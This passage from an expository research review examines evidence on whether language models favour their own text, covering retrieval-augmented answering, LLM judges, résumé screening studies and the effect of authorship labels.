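$$\text{SE}(\gamma)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{int}}^2+p(1-p)/n}{k-1}}$$

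Here $k$ is the number of models, $n$ the number of trials per cell, $p$ the typical LLM-win share and $\sigma_{\text{int}}$ the size of the pairing quirks, which Żatuchin estimates at 0.037. More trials shrink only the second term in the numerator. With $p=0.7$, five models and 200 trials per cell give a standard error of about 0.025. Raising the trials to 3,000 per cell lowers it to 0.019 but takes 75,000 trials in total. Ten models with 200 trials per cell lower it to 0.016 with only 20,000 trials. Including several models per vendor would also separate own-model preference from same-family preference.

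Żatuchin adds that three models would be enough to detect a premium of 0.10, but this can't be right for the permutation test, because its smallest possible $p$ with three models is 1/6.

The study has other limits that come from the original data. The models are old, only one pair is from the same vendor, and each generator wrote only one text per item. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurement of how AI engines describe brands, and states that the answer to this question is relevant to that business. The counts are public, so anyone can recompute the figures.

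### When models read for an answer

A different kind of experiment did find own-model preference. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system searches for relevant documents and a language model answers the user's question from them. Some systems also have a model write a background passage, which may conflict with the retrieved documents.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models questions, each with one passage from Wikipedia and one that a model had written to answer it. One question asked for the Allies' name for the First World War line that the Germans called the Siegfried Line. The Wikipedia passage gave the right answer, the Hindenburg Line, and the machine-written passage gave "Westwall". The main tests used only questions like this, which the model had answered correctly when given only the Wikipedia passage and wrongly when given only the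 machine-written one. The two passages were about the same length and appeared in random order.

When the models read their own passage beside the retrieved one, they mostly followed the wrong passage. GPT-4 correctly answered 18% of such questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 scored between 15% and 22%.

Tan and colleagues measure the preference by comparing the share of answers that match the generated passage with the share that match the retrieved one:

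$$\text{DiffGR}=\frac{\rho_{\text{gen}}-\rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}}+\rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

The measure runs from −1, when the model always follows the retrieved passage, to +1, when it always follows the generated one. The four models also read one another's passages, which makes a four-by-four grid. Żatuchin applies the same method to this grid and finds $\gamma=+0.148$ with $p=1/24$, or 0.042, the lowest p-value possible with four models. Passages from three of the four models influenced the model that wrote them more than they influenced any other.

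DiffGR spans two units and a share spans one, so 0.148 on the DiffGR scale means that models followed their own passages about 7 percentage points more often, among answers that matched either passage. This is well above the 2-point premium in the choice experiments, though the ratio is smaller than the nearly eightfold one obtained by comparing the raw figures.

Much of the excess seems to be a preference for text from the same model family. DiffGR averages 0.595 when models read their own passages, 0.555 when they read passages from the same vendor's other model, and 0.393 when they read the other vendor's. The gap between a model's own passages and those of the same vendor's other model is only 0.04, or 2 percentage points. The filter depends on both the writer and the reader, so the cells contain different questions, which may explain some of the variation.

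### Own text or familiar beliefs

Each generated passage in this experiment contains what the model that wrote it learned in training. If GPT-4 mistakenly associates the Siegfried Line with the name "Westwall", it may include that mistake in a passage. When GPT-4 later reads the passage, the wrong answer matches the one it would have given anyway. A model that always followed the passage closer to its own answers would follow its own passages most often, even if their style and authorship had no effect on it. Models from the same vendor probably share many mistakes because their training is similar, so this agreement could also explain the family effect.

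Tan and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation. They asked each model the questions without any passage and kept only those where its unaided answer differed from the answers in both passages. The general preference for generated passages hardly changed. When GPT-3.5 read a passage it had generated alongside a retrieved one, 68% of its answers followed the generated passage and 13% the retrieved one. This gives a DiffGR of 0.68, compared with 0.66 before the questions were filtered. Agreement with a model's unaided answer is therefore not the main reason for the general preference.

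It may still account for some of the extra preference for a model's own text. In the filtered Natural Questions results, $\gamma$ is +0.104 instead of +0.148, and $p$ rises to 2/24, or 0.083. The assignment that gives a higher $\gamma$ than the true one swaps the two Llama models, so that each one's passages count as the other's.

The filter is also incomplete. If GPT-3.5 gives one answer unaided and a different one when it writes a passage, both answers came from its own memory. The filter removes agreement with the model's preferred, unaided answer but not with the one it wrote in the passage.

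Żatuchin argues that the two experiments measure different things because the machine and human texts in the choice experiments describe the same item from the same facts. That premise holds fairly well for products and papers but not for films, whose plot summaries the generators wrote from memory. A model choosing between two summaries may prefer the one that matches its own memory of the film. The own-model estimate is largest for films, at +0.054, which fits this explanation but is too uncertain to establish it.

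The wider preference for generated passages has more ordinary causes. Generated passages often repeat the question's wording, and Tan and colleagues found a stronger preference for them where they exceeded retrieved passages in similarity to the question by a larger margin. Retrieval systems also cut articles into pieces of about 100 words, so a retrieved passage may be incomplete. When the researchers cut longer generated texts to the same length, keeping similarity to the question nearly constant, Llama 2 13B's DiffGR on Natural Questions fell from 0.61 to 0.22.

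Rewriting the retrieved passage has an even larger effect. *Align Documents to Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of conflict but rewrites the correct passage around the question. On Natural Questions, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 19% to 77% and Mistral 7B's from 16% to 73%. The wrong machine-written passage was still there, so its origin can't have been decisive. But the rewriting changes both the passage's style and how directly it answers the question, and the result doesn't show which mattered.

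### Paraphrases instead of memories

Researchers can largely separate a model's preference for its own text from its preference for claims it already believes by having it paraphrase human passages rather than write from memory. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They used 1,000 passages from Natural Questions and 1,000 from MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries with passages marked relevant.

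GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 first rated passages from one to five for quality. Both rated their own paraphrases above the human originals, which Chen, Jin and colleagues describe as self-preference. But on Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 gave its own paraphrases 4.13 and Llama 2's 4.19, while Llama 2 gave its own 3.94 and GPT-3.5's 3.91. The models' ratings of their own paraphrases average 4.035 and their ratings of each other's average 4.05, so $\gamma$ is about −0.015 of a rating point. On MS MARCO it is −0.010. By the definition used here, the ratings show a general preference for machine text but no own-model preference.

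The models next rated how suitable each passage was for answering the question. GPT-3.5 then showed no significant preference for machine text. Llama 2's preference fell by about half on MS MARCO but roughly doubled on Natural Questions, so the paper's title is too broad for that model. The added preference for a model's own text was about 0.05 points on both datasets, which is very small given that individual ratings vary by about a point.

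In a third test, the models answered questions from two passages and reported which one they had used. When the passages were both true or both false, the models chose their own in 41% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, the other writer and the data. They chose the first passage in 55% to 75% of cases.

When a model's own paraphrase contained a false answer and the human passage a true one, the models followed the human passage 67% to 81% of the time. Tan and colleagues' models did nearly the opposite. The most likely reason is that Tan and colleagues' passages were written to answer the question, so they addressed it more directly than a paraphrase, which keeps the structure of the original. Chen, Jin and colleagues also tried passages that models wrote from a question and its answer, using 100 from each data set. GPT-3.5 chose these over the alternative 86% of the time on Natural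 Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, compared with 38% and 57% for Llama 2.

GPT-3.5 also followed the true passage more often when it already knew the answer. It did so 79% of the time on MS MARCO questions it always answered correctly unaided, compared with about 60% on questions it always got wrong. Some of the apparent preference for facts is therefore agreement with what the model already knows.

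Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*. They prepared fourteen versions of the same retrieved Wikipedia pages, including the originals, paraphrases, summaries, lists of facts and extracts. Four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters then answered 2,391 questions from each version. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B did the rewriting, and two of the four answering models were smaller models from the same families.

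Neither reader did better with its own family's paraphrases. Gemma 3 12B answered 79.4% of questions correctly when it read Gemma's paraphrases and 80.7% when it read Llama's, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.8% correctly with either. With summaries, the Llama reader did worse on its own family's text, answering 70.6% correctly compared with 78.7% on Gemma's.

Ross and colleagues attribute most differences between versions to *answer retention*, the share of answer-bearing pages that still support the answer after rewriting. Llama's summaries retained it 94.4% of the time and Gemma's 97.8%. That difference is in the same direction as the 8-point gap but too small to explain all of it. Even incoherent text produced by a program that deletes about half of the words gave 76% to 79% accuracy, because the answer nearly always remained. One reader, Mistral Nemo, didn't follow the pattern and did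 better with summaries than with full pages.

This experiment measures how useful a version is, not which version a model prefers. All five pages in a prompt had the same treatment, so a machine-written version never competed with a human one. A reader could extract answers equally well from both versions and still favour one when they conflict.

### Writing for one system or for all

Someone who writes for these systems needs to know whether one version of a page will work for all of them. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, studied this in search systems where a language model writes an answer from web pages and cites them. For each query, they took the most and least prominently cited pages, had a language model explain the difference, and condensed thousands of explanations into a short list of rules.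 They did this for systems built on Gemini, GPT and Claude.

The lists of rules overlap heavily. Gemini and GPT share 15 of the 19 distinct keywords in their two lists, a Jaccard index of 79%. Claude shares 16 of 19 with each of them, or 84%. The shared rules include citing credible sources, stating the conclusion first and covering the whole topic.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the method. Gemini models wrote the explanations and merged the rules for all three systems. Their instructions listed factors to consider, such as completeness, structure and conciseness, which reappear among the rules. Better evidence of agreement is that pages rewritten by Gemini's rules also became more prominent in the GPT and Claude systems, though each system's own rules worked best. Żatuchin puts that advantage at 1% to 8%.

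Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rewriting in the main tests, and rewriting raised scores most with the Gemini system. On the set of research questions, the rewritten page's score rose by about 24 points with Gemini, 16 with GPT and 10 with Claude. This could be same-family preference, but because these tests used only one rewriter, the Gemini system might respond just as strongly to rewriting by any model.

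The kind of page made more difference than the system reading it. Within Gemini, rules for shopping queries shared only 35% to 40% of their keywords with rules for general questions. Shopping pages did better with specifications and step-by-step guidance, and research pages with explanations of causes. *E-GEO* (2025) tested seven rewriting models on five shopping systems and also found that the best rewriting instructions converged on one strategy that worked across systems.

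If models share a preference, a seller can prepare one good machine-friendly listing and use it everywhere, and the quality of the writing model matters more than whether it matches the buyer's assistant. In Laurito and colleagues' product data, the five models choosing between listings picked GPT-4's over human ones 77% to 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's over human ones 55% to 76% of the time. Even GPT-3.5 therefore picked GPT-4's listings over human ones more often than it picked its own, so a seller whose buyers all used GPT-3.5 would still have done better with GPT-4.

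If own-model preference were large, a seller would have to either write a version for each major assistant and find a way to show each one the right version, or write for the most popular assistant and accept being chosen less often by the rest. That assistant's vendor would also gain, because its writing tool would sell better for reasons unrelated to the quality of its prose. With a preference of 2 points, or even the 4 or 5 that the choice data don't rule out, few sellers would find the extra versions worth the trouble.

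Pages that answer factual questions are somewhat different, because a model may favour a passage that agrees with the answer it would give without that passage. A writer can't do much about this when the model's answer is wrong, but can state the answer in the question's terms and keep it in a passage that still makes sense when a retrieval system extracts it from the page.

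## Models judging their own, related and unrelated models' text

The choice experiments gave little sign that models favour their own text. The belief that they do comes mainly from experiments with a different task, in which a model judges the quality of several texts, including one it wrote. Some of these experiments compare the judge's text with a person's, and others, which matter more here, compare it with another model's.

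### Recognition or familiarity

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. The researchers then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one it had written. They used the probability the model gave to each answer, averaged over both orders of the summaries.

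GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones, and they preferred their own text most strongly when the alternative was human-written.

The researchers had no independent ratings of the summaries, so a model may have preferred its own because they were better. They argue indirectly that quality wasn't the only reason. If GPT-4's summaries were better than Llama 2's and both models scored them accordingly, GPT-4 might give its own summaries a preference of 0.7 and Llama 2 might give its own 0.3, which adds up to 1. In the experiment, the two scores added up to more than 1 for every pair of models, so each model favoured its own summaries more than the other model favoured them. This was also true of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which share a vendor, so a preference for the vendor's style can't explain the whole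 effect.

Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to test whether recognition causes the preference. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models were more than 90% accurate. Across the training runs, a model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. The trained models didn't write better summaries than before, so better writing doesn't explain the link.

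Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated questions, such as which of two summaries is longer or has more vowels. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers treat this as evidence that the training had no confounding side effects, but it could also count against their hypothesis. If training that has nothing to do with authorship shifts recognition and preference together, something else may be causing both changes. One candidate is confidence, since training on recognition made the models' answers to recognition questions more extreme. The two prompts are also similar, so a model trained to answer with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked about quality. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully established the cause.

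Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a cause of self-preference that doesn't require a judge to recognize its own text. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare unlabeled answers from two models, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs. Their bias score is how often a judge agrees with people who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, for a score of 0.52, the highest of the eight.

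That number is weak evidence of favouritism, because it can be high without any when one model's answers are usually better. In the underlying counts, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons (88%) and GPT-4 preferred its own in 2,012 (90%), a difference of only 2 percentage points. A judge that picked GPT-4's answer in a random 88% of cases would agree with people 88% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer and 12% of the time when they didn't. Its "bias" would be the difference, 0.76.

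For the six judges whose word probabilities were available, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then compared pairs that contained the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

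If this is right, own-model preference is a special case of a preference for familiar text. One can write the idea as

$$\text{score}_j(t)=Q(t)-\beta\,\log \text{PPL}_j(t)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the quality of text $t$, $\text{PPL}_j(t)$ is its perplexity to judge $j$, and $\beta$ is the weight that the judge gives to familiarity. Nothing in the formula refers to the author. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-perplexity is 1.0 for the judge's own text, 1.1 for a related model's, 1.3 for an unrelated model's and 2.0 for a person's. With equal quality and $\beta=1$, the judge's own text leads the human text by 1.0 and the unrelated model's text leads it by 0.7. Only the remaining 0.3 would count as a preference for the judge's own text over an unrelated model's, and a person who wrote equally predictable prose would get the same advantage.

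The evidence for this account is only correlational. The study did not vary a text's perplexity while holding its quality constant, and predictable answers may also be better ones. Comparing the judges with people partly addresses this problem. GPT-4, which had the highest bias score, could not be included because its probabilities were unavailable. Later models, including Llama 3.1, also favoured predictable answers when judging the existing answers.

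### Résumés written by people and by the judge

The largest self-preference figures in circulation come from research on hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés from a résumé-building site. The résumés covered 24 occupations and were written before language models were in wide use. The researchers removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had nine models each write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest. Each model then saw its own summary and the human one in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger candidate.

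Xu and colleagues report the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one. A figure of 82% means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The table converts their results to the share that went to the model's own summary, where 50% means no preference.

| Judge | New summary | New, adjusted for quality | Revised summary | Revised, adjusted for quality |
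|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 91% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 84% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 97% | 83% | 96% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 89% | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98% | 89% | 90% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 86% | 95% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 64% | 75% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63% | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 49% | 45% | 47% |

The headline range in the current version is 67% to 82%, the adjusted gap for the first six models with new summaries. It replaces the 68% to 92% that Xu and colleagues gave in the conference abstract of October 2025, so adjusted figures above 82% are out of date.

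The new summaries do not isolate the effect of wording as well as the researchers suggest. In one of their sample pairs, the human summary says that the applicant wants a customer-service job and is good at solving network problems. GPT-4o's version mentions a university degree, two languages, good customer satisfaction and work as a teacher and nursing aide, all taken from the rest of the same résumé. The judge was given only the summaries and had to pick the stronger candidate, so choosing the one with more qualifications is hardly a bias.

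The revised summaries are a better test because each model only polished the human summary and was told to keep every claim and add none. GPT-4o's adjusted share fell from 91% to 74%. The other large models' shares also fell, but all stayed above 70%, so much of the preference remains when the facts are nearly the same.

It is less clear what the adjustment removes. Xu and colleagues fit a regression that controls for features such as length, long words, emotional tone and pronouns, and for how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. These features mostly measure style, so they may miss real differences in clarity, and the result would then still include some preference that was deserved. Controlling for them may also remove part of the bias, if the bias is a preference for those same features. The regression compares summaries within each pair, which removes the effect of anything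 the two have in common but not of the difference in quality between them.

For three of the judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B), people also rated the new summaries without knowing who wrote them. All three judges consistently chose their own summary even where people thought the human one was better. This is stronger evidence that quality alone doesn't explain the preference, but it comes from three people per judge, who each rated 30 pairs and could read the full résumé.

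### Résumés written by two models

All of the figures above compare the judge's own text with human text. GPT-4o, for example, never chose between a human summary and one by DeepSeek. A 91% share, like a single diagonal cell in the earlier grids, could therefore come entirely from a general preference for machine text.

Xu and colleagues also had the same three judges compare their own summaries with one another's, and the judges did not consistently prefer their own. With revised summaries, GPT-4o chose its own over the human one 90% of the time, but over DeepSeek's or Llama's only about a quarter of the time. A preference for its own text would not explain this result. GPT-4o seems to favor polished machine prose and to rate the other two models' polishing above its own.

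DeepSeek preferred its own new summaries, choosing them 64% of the time over GPT-4o's and 84% of the time over Llama's. But GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, by a slightly larger margin than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's is therefore better explained by the appeal of the summaries than by self-preference.

To cancel out the appeal of the texts themselves, one can measure how much better model A's summaries do against model B's when A is the judge than when B is. The following gains are averages over the three pairs of models, in percentage points.

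| Summaries | Unadjusted | Adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|
| New | 16 | 2 |
| Revised | 8 | 4 |

Each gain combines two preferences, A's for its own text and B's for its own, so the average preference per model is about half as large, or 2 to 4 points for revised summaries. The unadjusted figure for new summaries is harder to interpret because Llama barely distinguished between its own summaries and the others, which were also the ones with differing facts. If Llama failed to identify the better summary, DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's correct preferences for their own summaries would look like favouritism by comparison.

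The résumé study is therefore compatible with the choice experiments, which found almost no extra preference for a model's own text over other models' text. In those experiments, models chose their own product listings over human ones 79% of the time, and the share for other models' listings differed by one point. The résumé figures of 83% to 91% are comparable to the 79%, not to the one-point difference. The résumé study also used somewhat newer judges and a different task, since a résumé summary is partly a sample of the applicant's writing.

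When Xu and colleagues used human ratings to control for quality in comparisons between models, none of the three model judges showed a statistically significant self-preference. But the test was too small to rule out a large one. Llama's estimated bias toward its own text over GPT-4o's was 13%, with an interval from −22% to 47%.

### Simulated hiring

Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on applicants by simulating shortlists with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. Each pool had five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with one written by the judge. The judge chose four of the ten entries for interview. They repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations.

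Applicants who used the judge's own model were reportedly 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting and the smallest in the automobile trade and agriculture. This wording probably understates the effect, because the paper's chart plots the machine-written percentage minus the human-written one. If these percentages are shares of the shortlist, a gap of 60 points means that machine-written summaries take an average of 3.2 of the four places. Each machine-written summary then has a 64% chance of making the shortlist, four times the 16% chance of a human-written one.

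However, the simulation can't show that applicants need the same model as the employer, because the judging model wrote every machine-written summary in the pool. Those summaries also included facts that the human-written ones left out. An applicant can reasonably conclude that a model-written summary helps with these screeners, but not that the choice among good models matters much.

Both proposed remedies leave it unclear whether the judge prefers its own text or machine text in general. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé cut the adjusted gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues present this as a way to disrupt self-recognition, but the instruction covers all machine text, not just the judge's own.

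The other remedy adds the two smallest Llama models to the judge and takes a majority vote, which cut the gaps to between 23 and 30 points. Adding two judges that chose at random would be enough to halve any preference. It would also halve the main judge's advantage over chance in telling a good résumé from a bad one, which would be a serious drawback for an employer.

### Favouritism or poor judgment

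Comparisons between models don't show whether the judge's own text was actually better. *Beyond the Surface* uses three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as reference judges of quality. The bias score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the reference judges give those answers. To check the reference judges, people compared a large and a small Llama model's answers to 100 instructions. People preferred the large model's answer 63% of the time and the reference judges preferred it 66% of the time, but people and the reference judges agreed on only 74% of individual pairs.

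Under this control, most larger models show little bias. In one comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 preferred its own answers 0.4 percentage points more often than the reference judges did, while the 8-billion version did so 21.6 points more often. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers over Llama's in 52.3% of cases, slightly less often than the reference judges, who preferred them in 54.5%. Models trained to reason at length before answering were no less biased as a group, with an excess ranging from under 1 point to about 5.

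The largest bias, 41.7 points, was measured in the smallest judge, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters that compared its own answers with those of a Llama model 140 times its size. This result could come from random choice rather than favouritism. If the judge's answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it chose at random, it would pick them 50% of the time and score 42. Subtracting the deserved win rate corrects for the quality of the answers, but not for the judge's inability to recognise that quality.

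The same problem is more acute in tasks with right answers. Chen and colleagues had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own mathematics answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

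Those two percentages can both be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge chooses it in all 950 and in 43 of the other 50. Then 950 of its 993 votes for itself are correct, or 96%, but it has also chosen its own answer in 86% of the pairs where that answer was wrong. A high share of legitimate self-preference is therefore weak evidence of how a judge treats its own errors.

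*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also replaces the judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers and subtracts the votes those answers get, because a judge might accept the same mistake from any model. For open-ended tasks, an answer counts as wrong if reference judges preferred the other one.

Over 37,448 comparisons from four earlier experimental set-ups, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control. A sentence in the paper's abstract seems to reverse this figure, but the results in the body support 10.4%. With the control, about half of the individual results lose statistical significance, and 44% show no self-preference or the opposite. The self-preference that remains is uneven.

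| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 33% | −5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54% | +20 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65% | +23 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62% | +19 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 44% | +23 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49% | −18 points |
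| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47% | −23 points |

The last two rows repeat the experiment of Panickssery and colleagues, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both chose their own weaker summaries less often than they chose other models' weaker summaries. This removes much of the support for the original finding, at least where the model's own summary is the worse one. The samples are small, with 59 to 173 such summaries per result.

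In general knowledge, however, several large models still favour their own wrong answers by around 20 points. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Some of this gap could come from the judge agreeing with its own answer, since the other model may have given a different wrong one. When the researchers compared only answers that made the same mistake, the results were less precise but consistent with the main ones. This makes it likelier that the judge is responding to how the answer is argued, or recognising its own text. The large models make few mistakes, so these figures rest on little data. Qwen2.5 72B gave 50 wrong answers in general knowledge and only 20 in mathematics.

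Reasoning step by step before voting is a popular remedy for self-preference, and Chen and colleagues found that judges who did so voted for fewer of their own wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applies the same control, subtracting votes for other models' wrong answers, and finds no consistent benefit. Qwen models often favoured their own answers more when they reasoned first. Reasoning may make judges better at the problem without reducing their preference for their own answers.

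In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to compare only answers of equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, then paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. To filter out judges that guess, they excluded any that picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more. They then counted how often each remaining judge picked its own answer and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include its answers, to remove position effects and general style preferences.

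Several of the most capable models passed the competence test but still strongly preferred their own text. Having judges score one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced this self-preference by 31.5% on average.

Answers paired as "equal" are less equal in quality than that label suggests, because the scores used to pair them are noisy. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. When a strong model's answer ties with a weak model's, the strong model's answer was probably scored too low and the weak model's too high. The strong model's answer will then tend to be better, and a competent judge should prefer it. This would make the best models look the most biased toward their own answers even if they judged fairly. Three experts who sorted especially close answers into groups of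 equal quality agreed with the automatic pairing 79.8% of the time, which is good but doesn't rule out this problem.

Two studies from the second half of 2026 compare many judges on the same material and reach opposite results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, and the difference was largest for the two GPT judges. Claude Opus, whose answers the other judges also ranked first overall, placed them almost one rank higher than the others did.

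How biased a model appears here also depends on the measure. Opus put its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, which looks like extreme bias, but gave it a score only 0.02 points higher than the other judges did, which looks like none. The win rate doesn't account for what other judges thought of the answer, and the score depends on how generous each judge is. The fairest of the three measures is therefore the difference between the rank a model gives its own answer and the rank other judges give it.

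*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* finds no significant self-preference across its ten judges once it controls for quality. Before the control, Kimi K2.6 gave its own work the largest advantage, but nearly every other judge also rated that work among the best. The remaining positive effects came from two judges that hardly distinguished good work from bad, and disappeared when those judges were excluded. The judges varied a good deal, so a few may favour themselves even though the average is near zero.

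The studies may disagree because they used different material. The story constraints in the second study contain none of the model's prose, while a medical answer contains both its prose and its medical opinions. A judge may rank an answer higher for recommending the treatment it would recommend itself, just as models that read passages to answer a question may follow the passage that agrees with them. If self-preference comes from familiar wording or shared beliefs, it should appear in medical answers and not in a list of constraints.

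Changing the text's style gave similar evidence. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in a common style before they were judged. The bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (the model before its training as an assistant) fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. As with any rewriting, the bias may also have fallen because the judge was less able to recognize its own text. Some bias remained, perhaps because the content still agreed with what the judge would have written.

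### Related models

If familiarity causes self-preference, a judge should also favour text from models that resemble it. The strength of that preference affects the result of every study that uses other models as a control. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time, for those of a model from the same vendor 55% of the time, and for those of an unrelated model 40% of the time. Its self-preference appears to be 5 points with the related model as the control and 20 points with the unrelated one. Both figures are correct, but only the 5-point figure separates a preference for the judge's own text from a preference for text from related models.

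The question-answering experiment in the previous section showed a similar pattern, with models following passages from their own vendor's other model almost as readily as their own. The product, paper and film choices showed no family effect, though they included only one pair of related models. For judges, the evidence that a family effect exists is stronger than the evidence on its size. Awuni and colleagues, whose own design varies the judge's family, cite earlier work that found same-family preference when judges score against a list of criteria, and a finding that judges favour models that behave like them. If similar behaviour drives the preference, the vendor's name is only a rough guide to which models a judge will favour.

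Unrelated models can become more alike through shared training data. *Beyond the Surface* trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which come from different companies, on the same collection of conversations, and both models' bias towards their own answers fell. The researchers expected this, since models trained on the same examples should write and judge more similarly. Training could also create a new preference, because a model trained on another company's outputs may come to write more like that company's models, and a judge from that company may then prefer its text.

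Yang and colleagues use the established term "preference leakage" for a judge's bias towards particular model families. *Beyond the Surface* chose reference judges of different types from the models under test, but some judges were still related to the models. Google makes both the reference judge Gemini and the tested model Gemma, and another reference judge, DeepSeek-V3, helped assess a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. If the reference judges favour these related models, they raise the win rate that the models seem to deserve, and the study underestimates how much those models favour themselves.

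## What models do when told who wrote a text

In almost every experiment so far, the models were given texts without being told who wrote them. To test how models respond to a named author, experimenters keep the text the same and change only a label saying who wrote it.

In paired comparisons, evaluators see the human and machine versions of a text with no labels, true labels, or swapped labels. The label effect is the machine text's share of choices under swapped labels minus its share under true labels. Both conditions use the same texts, so differences in their quality cancel out.

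Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, applied this design to Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models picked the passage that better matched each style. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote their own versions, and all 14 judged every version against Queneau's.

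*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) had tested people in the same way. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, compared human and machine versions of encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The table shows how often they chose the machine's text.

| Evaluators and texts | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect in points |
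|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's style exercises (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models, the same exercises | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 14 models, exercises by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |
| People, introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
| People, news summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
| People, persuasive paragraphs | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |

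People and models both marked down text labelled "AI", regardless of who wrote it. Swapping the labels changes both at once, so its effect is roughly double that of adding labels to unlabelled texts. With the 13 models, the machine's text lost about 20 points when the labels were true and gained about 15 when they were false.

The original labels in the Queneau experiment were unequal, because one named a celebrated author and the other GPT-4. Queneau's name is also a fair reason to think that a passage matches the style, since the styles are his own. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on models with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" and "a human". The effect was about as large each time, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

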